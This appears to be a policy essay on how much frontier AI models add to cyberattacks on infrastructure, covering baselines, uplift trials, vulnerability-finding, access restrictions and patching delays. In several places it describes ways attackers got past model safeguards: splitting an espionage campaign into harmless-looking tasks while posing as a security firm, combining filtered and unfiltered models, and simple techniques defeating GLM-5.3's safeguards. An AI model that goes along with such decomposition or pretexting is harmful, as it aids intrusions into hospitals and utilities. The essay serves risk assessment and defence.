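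The FBI named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), so outsiders can't check how close any intruder got to industrial equipment. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA had responded that week or earlier to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, some on infrastructure organisations. These accounts are good evidence of targeting and intrusion. They don't show that AI-assisted attackers have caused physical disruption, but stolen passwords and network plans are what an attacker would need to cause it later.

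### What "immediate" can fairly mean

How imminent a threat is depends on both how soon attackers could strike and how long defenders need to prepare, so the same model can be an immediate threat to one utility and a distant one to another. A water company with its pump controls on the open internet faces an immediate threat from anybody who finds them, but it could remove most of that threat in an afternoon by disconnecting the controls. A power company that needs two years to rebuild the separation between its networks is in a worse position, even if no attacker is likely to be ready for six months.

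As of December 2026, AI-assisted break-ins to office networks are already happening. Ransomware outages at hospitals and pipelines that depend on their office computers can also be called imminent, but a long regional blackout can't yet. Models can probably do more of the work needed to cause a blackout than most people assumed in the spring, but there is no public evidence that a group with both the motive and the access to a plant is close to causing one. It is reasonable to say that such an attack could come within a year or two. A claim that it will come within weeks would need evidence about a particular group, which an intelligence agency might have but a laboratory test can't provide.

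The clearest reason for a stronger warning would be evidence that AI-assisted intruders had entered a control network and changed a controller's instructions, even if the equipment kept running. Another would be a model that repeatedly disrupted a realistic test plant while experienced staff tried to stop it. If a hostile group could do this with a model that anyone can download, the timing of an attack would depend mainly on when the group decided to act.

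Utilities could invite testers to use the strongest models, without safeguards, against copies of their real control networks. If the models kept failing at the same barrier, even with ten times the computing budget, operators with that barrier could reasonably treat the danger as further off. They would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, but about two months later the best models no longer did.

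A period without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If AI-assisted attackers caused one serious physical disruption a month on average, the chance of six months without one would be about one in 400. If they caused one every two years, the chance would be 78%. Many small utilities also don't monitor their control networks, so they wouldn't detect an intruder who was already inside and waiting to attack.

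## How much a model adds to what attackers could already do

How much a model adds to an attacker's abilities depends on what the attacker would use without it. Some attackers can already take over an office network, so a model that can do the same doesn't make them more dangerous.

### The choice of baseline

Some researchers compare a model with a world without AI, as SaferAI does in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Others compare it with the technology of a fixed year, such as 2023, or with the best model that attackers can already get.

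Suppose a gang without AI would break into 10 companies a year and do $100,000 of damage each time. It would break into 14 with the tools of 2023, 38 with the best model already on sale, and 40 with a new model.

| Baseline | Break-ins a year without the new model | Break-ins the new model adds | Damage it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 30 (300% more) | $3 million |
| Tools of 2023 | 14 | 26 (186% more) | $2.6 million |
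| Best model already on sale | 38 | 2 (5% more) | $200,000 |

A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the last row, because the gang would break into 38 companies even without it. A government that wants to know how much crime AI causes altogether needs the first row. Developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, so a company could correctly say that this model adds 5% or 300%, depending on the baseline.

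Much of the thinking about marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing models with published weights. An analyst first describes the threat, then estimates how much of the harm already happens without the model and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

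The steps about defences are easy to skip, but they can change the estimate of how much a model adds. A model that only improves the wording of phishing messages will get few extra messages past an email provider that blocks them because of their links and senders, but it could do a lot of harm if the provider relies on spotting bad grammar.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the tools people already have.

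### How small steps add up

Comparing each model with the best one already available makes sense for a single release, but it can allow a large increase in damage over many releases. Suppose developers accept any release that raises yearly damage by less than 10%, and each new model raises it by 9%. After ten releases, yearly damage is about 2.4 times what it was at the start, even though every release followed the rule. A rule that limited the total to 10% above the starting level would have stopped the second release.

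*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially in this way. It objects most strongly to developers judging each open-weight release against their own previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the growth could go undetected, because companies use different baselines and nobody measures the total risk.

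A related problem arises even if nobody releases a new model. Suppose three companies each have a model on the market, and each model independently has an 80% chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would fall only to 96%, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds about three percentage points. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept on similar grounds, arguing that it has become a way to justify unacceptable risks.

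*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

Marginal risk is still useful, because a developer that ignored it would withhold models that add nothing to what criminals can download for free. But society can't use marginal risk to decide how much total harm to accept, so somebody also has to track the total against a fixed baseline.

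### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on the rule. The company would have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

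Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies' safety frameworks, not just OpenAI's, referred to rivals' models in some way. Meta's went furthest, because a model reached its critical level only if a threatened catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would meet that test.

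Williams and colleagues think companies will struggle to apply such rules correctly. A company can't easily measure how capable a rival's model is, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. Even with perfect information, a company that loosened its own safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both.

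The last condition probably fails in cybersecurity. In Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1's filters, some successful exploits combined harmless-looking work from Fable with critical steps from a weaker model. A criminal with an unfiltered open model might therefore gain from looser filters on a better model. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count models they merely expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

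### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to set the same attack for people with AI and people without it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running a model as an agent, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

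All 40 people got into the internet-facing machines. Getting from there into the internal network was much harder, and 13 of the 20 people with AI managed it, compared with 3 of the 20 without. With so few people, the true difference in success rates could reasonably be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percentage points, but even a 20-point difference would matter.

AI seems to have helped mainly by getting more people past that barrier. Those who got inside found weaknesses on about eight machines each, whether or not they had AI, and the person with the highest score did not have it.

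The same DeepSeek model also attacked the network by itself. In a single run, it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average of 15.3 for people with AI and 5.6 for people without, but it never reached the internal network. One run is weak evidence that the model needed human help. The people with AI stepped in 1,131 times in total to steer it.

The people with AI were also less careful. Fifteen of the 20 attacked machines outside the area they had permission to test, compared with two of those without AI. A ransomware gang that works this way could break into a hospital or utility it hadn't meant to attack.

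An earlier and larger trial found much less uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest complete attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but the differences were generally too small to rule out chance.

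Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those results can't show whether the model gave no help or too little to change the outcome. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that it was more useful for starting an attack than for completing one. Safeguards also limited the help people got, as half of those with AI had requests refused.

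RAND's finding was out of date before it was published. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. A person only had to deal with programs that got stuck.

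The follow-up didn't test novices, so it doesn't show how many would have installed the software and used it properly. No one was defending the systems, and in one case a model saved time by using what an earlier model had left on the target. But the change is large enough that none of these problems is likely to explain it. Opus 4.6 was on general sale, so restricting Mythos Preview would not have kept this ability from anyone.

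In the NeuroGrid hacking contest, about 73% of 120 teams with AI completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without it, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The sample is bigger, but the comparison is weaker because teams chose which category to enter, and those with AI may have been keener or more skilled to begin with.

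Accounts of the contest also disagree about who benefited most. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less-skilled teams. This may partly be because they measured different things. The organiser's announcement, carried by Business Wire, reports up to 4.1 times more output in the time available for elite teams, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. AI could help weak teams solve their first challenge and also help strong teams work faster.

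A more basic limitation of these trials for release decisions is that their control groups had no AI. A developer would learn more by giving the control group the best model already on the market. RAND's follow-up comes closest to this comparison because it shows what changed between 2025 and 2026, but the change came from replacing chatbots with agents as well as from better models.

### Expert estimates

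SaferAI and its collaborators asked experts to estimate how much AI helps attackers, because nobody can run a trial in which a hostile state attacks a real power station. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and calculates the expected harm from each with and without useful AI.

The experts had to use test scores to estimate the risk of real attacks. For example, they might learn that a model can exploit a particular flaw in real software, and then estimate how likely a gang with that model would be to break into a small firm. This is difficult, and the experts disagreed most about numbers with no upper limit, such as how many new attackers AI would attract.

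SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for anything implausible.

Human and simulated experts both estimated one of the attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates for the other eight attacks may therefore be too low.

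The AI of late 2025 gave attackers uplift in seven of the nine modelled cases, with the largest uplift for amateur phishing. AI did not consistently favour either low-skill or high-skill attackers. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but the falls may be partly an artefact of the method, because the experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowered the averages.

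Two of the nine cases concern infrastructure, one at a small facility and one at a large facility. In both, a highly skilled group, at the second-highest of five levels, breaks into an office network, moves from there to the facility's equipment and disrupts it. For the large facility, the simulated experts said that the AI of late 2025 could not yet help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits involved. They thought that a model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks used could probably provide that help.

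As AI improved, the number of groups attacking large facilities grew relative to the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks rose more at the small ones. This may be because AI led more groups to attack large sites, such as big power stations, than it enabled to succeed.

Part of the hypothetical future in these estimates has already happened. Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the simulated experts were right, the infrastructure uplift should now be larger than their figures for 2025. However, SaferAI left out improvements in defences and assumed that attackers could get around all safeguards, and both choices raise the estimates. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

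The list of attacks has a more important gap for infrastructure. SaferAI left out infrastructure attacks by hobby hackers because they generally can't carry them out without AI. If AI made these attacks possible, that could be the largest uplift of all. It would also be hard to express as a multiple, since going from zero attacks a year to three is an infinite percentage increase.

### Repeating Mythos Preview's discoveries

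Another way to estimate marginal risk is to check whether older or cheaper models can do what a restricted model did. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tried this within days of Anthropic's announcement. It asked eight models to assess the faulty piece of code behind one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system (Fort, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*).

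All eight models detected the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with the $25 Anthropic charged per million tokens Mythos Preview read. Results varied widely on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One open model identified the whole problem, while another classified the code as secure.

However, AISLE gave the models a large advantage by showing them the faulty function and explaining how it received data from the network. An operating system contains a huge number of functions, and finding the faulty one is much of the work. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection, and AISLE had acknowledged that it wasn't testing whether the models could find the flaw unaided.

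In a follow-up test suggested by a reader, AISLE gave six of the models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model correctly reported every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports flaws whether or not they exist will "find" a real one when shown it, but an attacker who used it to search a whole operating system would have to sort through a huge number of false alarms.

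The security company Semgrep gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks*. Five models each had eight attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw in the complete file that contained it, and none produced a fully correct answer. The closest, Qwen 3.6-plus, mentioned the right function every time but treated it as the main problem only once.

Semgrep's test doesn't prove that Mythos Preview is in a different class from older models, because it used one simple prompt and a few attempts. According to Anthropic's technical notes, Mythos Preview found the flaw over about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. A fair comparison would give the older models the same budget and the same software for checking their answers. AISLE reports more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, found with a range of models, which suggests that such a system can do well without Mythos.

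An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to exploit it. The models AISLE tested could explain in general terms how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The hardest part was that the attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but the flaw left room for only about 300. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the attack across 15 requests, which none of the other models proposed. Some of them suggested shorter attacks that might have worked, but AISLE didn't test those attacks.

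Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from broader evidence, combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models roughly equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

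The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's credits had just paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of these flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

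Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and rates their severity more accurately. This helps defenders, who have limited time to read reports. It also helps attackers, though they need only one flaw they can exploit.

For a release decision in April, then, the marginal risk was probably larger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. A skilled group that could write its own exploits had less to gain from Mythos Preview than a group that could find flaws with cheap models but didn't know how to exploit them. By December, the baseline for assessing a new model had changed again, to Astra and Fable 5.1 with their filters.

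### AI in documented attacks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known case of AI in a real attack. In September, the company had noticed a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic was highly confident worked for the Chinese state, broke into a small number of the targets.

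The attackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download.

The 80 to 90% is the share of the work that AI did, which is different from uplift. A state's hackers could probably have broken into the same organisations without Claude, so AI may have added nothing to their chance of success against any one target, but it saved them labour. If a group's main constraint is staff and AI takes over 80% of their work, the group can run up to five times as many operations, or up to ten times as many at 90%.

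The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic's account, because the company didn't publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Some security researchers criticised it for that.

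Anthropic had described less-skilled attackers three months earlier, in its August 2025 threat report. One criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought such attacks would otherwise have needed a team. Another person was selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write it without AI. If so, AI greatly increased what the seller could do, but perhaps added little for the buyers, who could already get ready-made ransomware elsewhere.

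These reports show which attackers use AI and roughly how, but they have no control group, and they cover only the misuse that one company detected of its own models. The attacks of autumn 2026, including the ARTEX intrusions, resemble the espionage case in that AI seems to have increased the amount of hacking more than its sophistication. But nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened without AI.

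### A novice's fraud and a state's attack on a grid

An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, and a model helps most if it improves the step the attacker is worst at. The percentages below are invented to illustrate this.

| Attacker and step | Chance of success without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice finds a likely victim | 50% | 90% |
| Novice writes a convincing message | 10% | 80% |
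| Novice collects the money | 50% | 50% |
| State gets into a grid's control network | 90% | 98% |
| State works out how to cause a blackout | 50% | 55% |
| State stays hidden until it acts | 50% | 50% |

The novice's overall chance of success rises from 2.5% to 36%, a more than 14-fold increase. The state's rises by a factor of only 1.2, from 22.5% to about 27%, because it already had experts who could break in and the model helps little with the steps that limited its chances.

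A small uplift can still do more damage than a large one if each successful attack causes greater losses. If each fraud costs the victim $2,000, the model adds $670 in expected losses per attempt. If the blackout costs $3 billion, the model adds about $134 million, the same as it adds across 200,000 fraud attempts. But the blackout figure applies only if the state attacks, and the model doesn't change the fear of retaliation that mostly holds states back.

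The novice's uplift is smaller when the new model is compared with the best one already available. If free models already write a convincing message 78% of the time, a new one that does so 80% of the time adds less than one percentage point to the novice's overall chance of success. Defenders can also reduce the uplift. For example, a bank can delay unusual payments, which makes the money harder to collect even if the message is well written.

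A model would give the state more uplift if it could do things the state's specialists find slow or difficult, such as working out how an unfamiliar plant operates from stolen drawings or hiding from experienced defenders for months. Even a model that could do neither might let a state prepare attacks on 50 utilities with the staff it now needs for five. The state's chance of success at each utility would hardly change, but it could cause many failures at once, and there might not be enough repair crews and spare transformers to fix them all.

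Terrorists and hacktivists who want to damage infrastructure but lack the skill could gain the most from a new model. How much its release would add depends on whether they could already get a model with the same capabilities.

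## Whether restrictions keep attackers out long enough to matter

Restricting a model helps protect infrastructure if defenders fix more during the delay than attackers gain by other routes. Attackers may get past the identity checks, or wait until they can download a model that is just as good. Even if neither happens for half a year, the delay achieves little unless defenders fix weaknesses in that time.

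### Who gets past the identity checks

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were publicly available. For each other release condition, they estimate exposure, or how much of that harm would remain. They start with an attacker's chance of getting access and lower that figure if the developer has removed some abilities, limits how much each user can do, or catches misuse through monitoring. They then add an allowance for leaks.

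| Release condition | Exposure to the least skilled attackers | Exposure to state-level attackers | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Filtered access | 60% | 45% | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.1% | 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0% | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

Trusted access is weakest against the attackers most likely to be able to damage a power grid. Under it, exposure to state-level attackers is 90 times exposure to the least skilled. Anterola and colleagues assume that an ordinary swindler would rarely pass an identity check, while a foreign intelligence service could nearly always pose as a legitimate customer. Monitoring and the other limits therefore have to provide almost all of the reduction that brings exposure to state-level attackers down to 9%.

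This weakness doesn't show in the $0.32 billion total because Anterola and colleagues expect AI to add almost nothing to attacks on infrastructure, and 9% of that small amount is less than $1 million a year. But if AI doubled the number of infrastructure attacks and 10% of the extra ones succeeded, the added harm under public access would be $18 billion. Nine percent of that is $1.6 billion, five times the published total for all kinds of attack combined.

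They also calculate that a restriction would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The $1 billion is California's benchmark for a single catastrophe, which they use as a rough yardstick for a year's total. Their figures for trusted access average about 0.5%, which meets the target. Trusted access would miss it if real programmes let through a little more than three times the assumed exposure.

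Anterola and colleagues chose these percentages rather than measuring them. They cite no source for the figures and present them as targets for an auditor to check. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often criminals take over genuine accounts, and how often users get around the safeguards. Some of that data may not be public.

The fall from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion also overstates the benefit of trusted access. Because GPT-5.5 is still on public sale, restricting Mythos Preview could prevent at most $12 billion a year, the difference between the estimates for the two models.

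We have one real failure to compare with these assumptions. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced it, when the company had approved only about 50 organisations. This disproves any claim that limiting access to a small, carefully chosen group will keep everyone else out, but we can't use it to judge whether 0.1% or 9% is about right, because outsiders don't know how many people tried.

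Widening access, which critics of restriction have good reasons to want, also makes it more likely that an outsider gets in. If each approved organisation had a 0.2% chance each month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion in six months would be 45% with 50 organisations and 91% with 200, about the number Anthropic had after its June expansion. A developer that wants to include water companies and hospitals should therefore expect some intruders and plan to catch them quickly.

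### How far behind the open models are

Identity checks no longer keep attackers out once anyone can download an equally good model. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI). That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, advise caution about these scores because some come from only a few tests.

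Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag using an index of general ability. For each open model, he identified the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

The two estimates differ partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, nearly three weeks after Epoch AI published its estimate. The lag also grows each day that no better open model appears, so Kimi was 64 days behind on the day of its release and 93 days behind 29 days later.

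Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This makes sense for someone deciding which model to use, but it is wrong for judging a restriction, because a model like Mythos Preview wouldn't count while its developer was withholding it.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. In July, the UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, with closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, separate hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated office network, where a model has to sustain a long attack. Writing exploits may be even harder for open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro,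 never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers many abilities besides hacking, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

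Open models don't always lag further behind in cyber than in general ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it similar to a model from February in cyber and to one from the previous December overall. Companies can also close a particular gap on purpose, and Z.ai seems to have trained GLM-5.3 partly for code security.

For Mythos Preview, the lead can be measured more directly by when an open model caught up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. On September 29, Anthropic researchers wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in making a rival look careless, but Z.ai was worried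 enough about the model's cyber abilities to delay publishing its weights.

GLM-5.3 still scored a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 at least comparable to Mythos Preview, so an open model had clearly caught up by November 4, about seven months after the announcement. The lead therefore lasted about five months if GLM-5.3 was close enough to count as catching up, and about seven if it wasn't.

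In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were already making the restriction pointless. Open models were catching up, but his conclusion was some months premature. In AISI's tests, the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, was level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

The lead over attackers who rely on open models is five to seven months. Other attackers may catch up sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so anyone who could reliably defeat its filters would have cut the lead to about two months. Developers probably can't plan on more than half a year. AISI found that open models' lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months for most of 2025 but had already shrunk to four to seven by July. In December, it thought the gap had broadly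 held.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing had found 10,000 serious flaws by May, but that figure doesn't show how many had been patched. Anthropic said at the time that progress was limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws, and no longer by finding them.

The most detailed evidence on repairs comes from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings by September. About 10% appeared in the ledger, and under 1% had a fix. The table adds Anthropic's figures from May and VulnCheck's from November. The May figures are preserved in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and in a link blog quoting Anthropic. The November figures come from *After 7-months,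 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Disclosed or in the ledger | Recorded as fixed | Fixed, as a share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 0.4% |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | 0.8% |
| Early November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | 0.6% |

These percentages compare fixes with findings, which include everything the model flagged, at any level of severity, and people have checked only some of them. Of the 23,019 findings in May, the model rated 6,202 as serious. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that checks had by then confirmed 1,726 flaws as real and 1,094 of those as serious. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, so a fairer comparison is between fixes and the flaws in the ledger. The share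 fixed was then about 7% in September and 3% in November.

The term "disclosed" can also be misread. The September ledger includes findings that Anthropic later withdrew, and it lists only 2,096 findings, 8% of the total, as reported to a maintainer and still open.

The ledger also leaves out many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, points out that the ledger covers only the open-source findings Anthropic reports itself. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw it finds in its own products, the fix doesn't appear there. So nobody can apply Garrity's percentages to the 10,000 serious flaws, many of which may be in such products.

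*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Uncovers 10,000 High-Severity Vulnerabilities in Critical Software* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that came out of its work with Anthropic, more than all the fixes in the ledger in November. The ledger may also be slow to record fixes. Maintainers usually publish a flaw's number when they publish its repair, and VulnCheck traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic this year, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed.

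But open-source repairs look slow even with generous allowances. The ledger gained 105 fixes in the 15 weeks after May 22, or seven a week. Even if all of those fixes had been for serious flaws, clearing the serious flaws that people had already confirmed in May would take nearly three years at that rate. From September to November, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Some of the work was also wasted. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates by November, nearly eight times the number of recorded fixes. The curl project did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Rejecting false reports takes volunteers' time away from real ones, so sending maintainers more findings may slow repairs. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably have helped open-source software more in these months than more scanning.

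The number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of how much safer a program has become. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws, defenders have fixed 50, and an attacker's model finds five of the 100 at random, there is only about a 3% chance that all five have been fixed. If defenders have fixed 95, the chance is 77%. The first 50 fixes add much less protection than the last few. So it makes sense to concentrate on a few programs that many essential services share, as Mozilla could with one browser, instead of spreading the same effort over hundreds of projects.

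AI has also made it cheap to turn a published fix into an attack on people who haven't installed it. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, adds that a growing share of fixes are incomplete or can be bypassed, which leaves even people who install them exposed.

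Head starts for defenders produce many patches, but an organisation that is slow to install them may be worse off after a patch comes out than it was while nobody knew about the flaw.

### Six months against two patching schedules

This matters most for industrial equipment. Good figures on how fast operators patch pumps and turbines are scarce. A security vendor quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* describes "sparse patching schedules" for older cameras, door controls and building systems. That description fits operators' accounts of having to wait for planned maintenance, but it is not a measurement. The example below uses invented dates for an office that installs patches within a month and a plant that has to wait for its yearly shutdown.

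Defenders get a new model on day 0. They find a flaw in a program that both the office and the plant use, and the supplier publishes a fix on day 90. The office installs it on day 120 and the plant on day 300. Attackers need seven days to exploit the flaw once they have an equally good model.

| What happens | Days the office is exposed | Days the plant is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get the model on day 0 as well | 113 | 293 |
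| Attackers get an equivalent after six months, on day 180 | 0 | 113 |
| The same, but attackers with an older model work out the flaw within 10 days of the fix | 20 | 200 |

In the second row, the six-month lead protects the office completely. It shortens the plant's exposure by 180 days, more than the office's, but still leaves the plant exposed for almost four months. If attackers can learn from the fix, as in the last row, the lead shortens the office's and the plant's exposure by only 93 days each, and the plant is exposed for most of the time it would have been without any restriction. A three-month lead would produce the same result, because attackers with an equivalent model on day 93 would also be ready on day 100.

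A delay helps the plant, but much less than its operators might expect from a "six-month head start". They could do better by changing their own schedule. If the plant brought its shutdown forward to day 180, it would have no exposure in the second row and 80 days in the third. If it cut the equipment off from outside connections by day 90, before the fix came out, the flaw would be hard to reach in either case. But somebody would have to tell the plant about the flaw early, and suppliers usually keep such flaws secret until the fix is ready.

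The result also depends on whether attackers would have found this flaw on their own. If not, publishing the fix makes the plant less safe until day 300, and the office gains nothing from installing it. Counting on attackers to miss any particular flaw is risky when models find thousands, but nobody has measured how often attackers and defenders with similar models find the same ones. That overlap would be worth testing because the benefit of a head start depends on it.

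### Why a delay does less against fraud

Fraud exploits people and doesn't need an unpatched software flaw, so a head start gives defenders no flaw to fix. Banks could use six months to add checks on unusual payments, but they don't need early access to a restricted model to add them, and existing scams already justify them.

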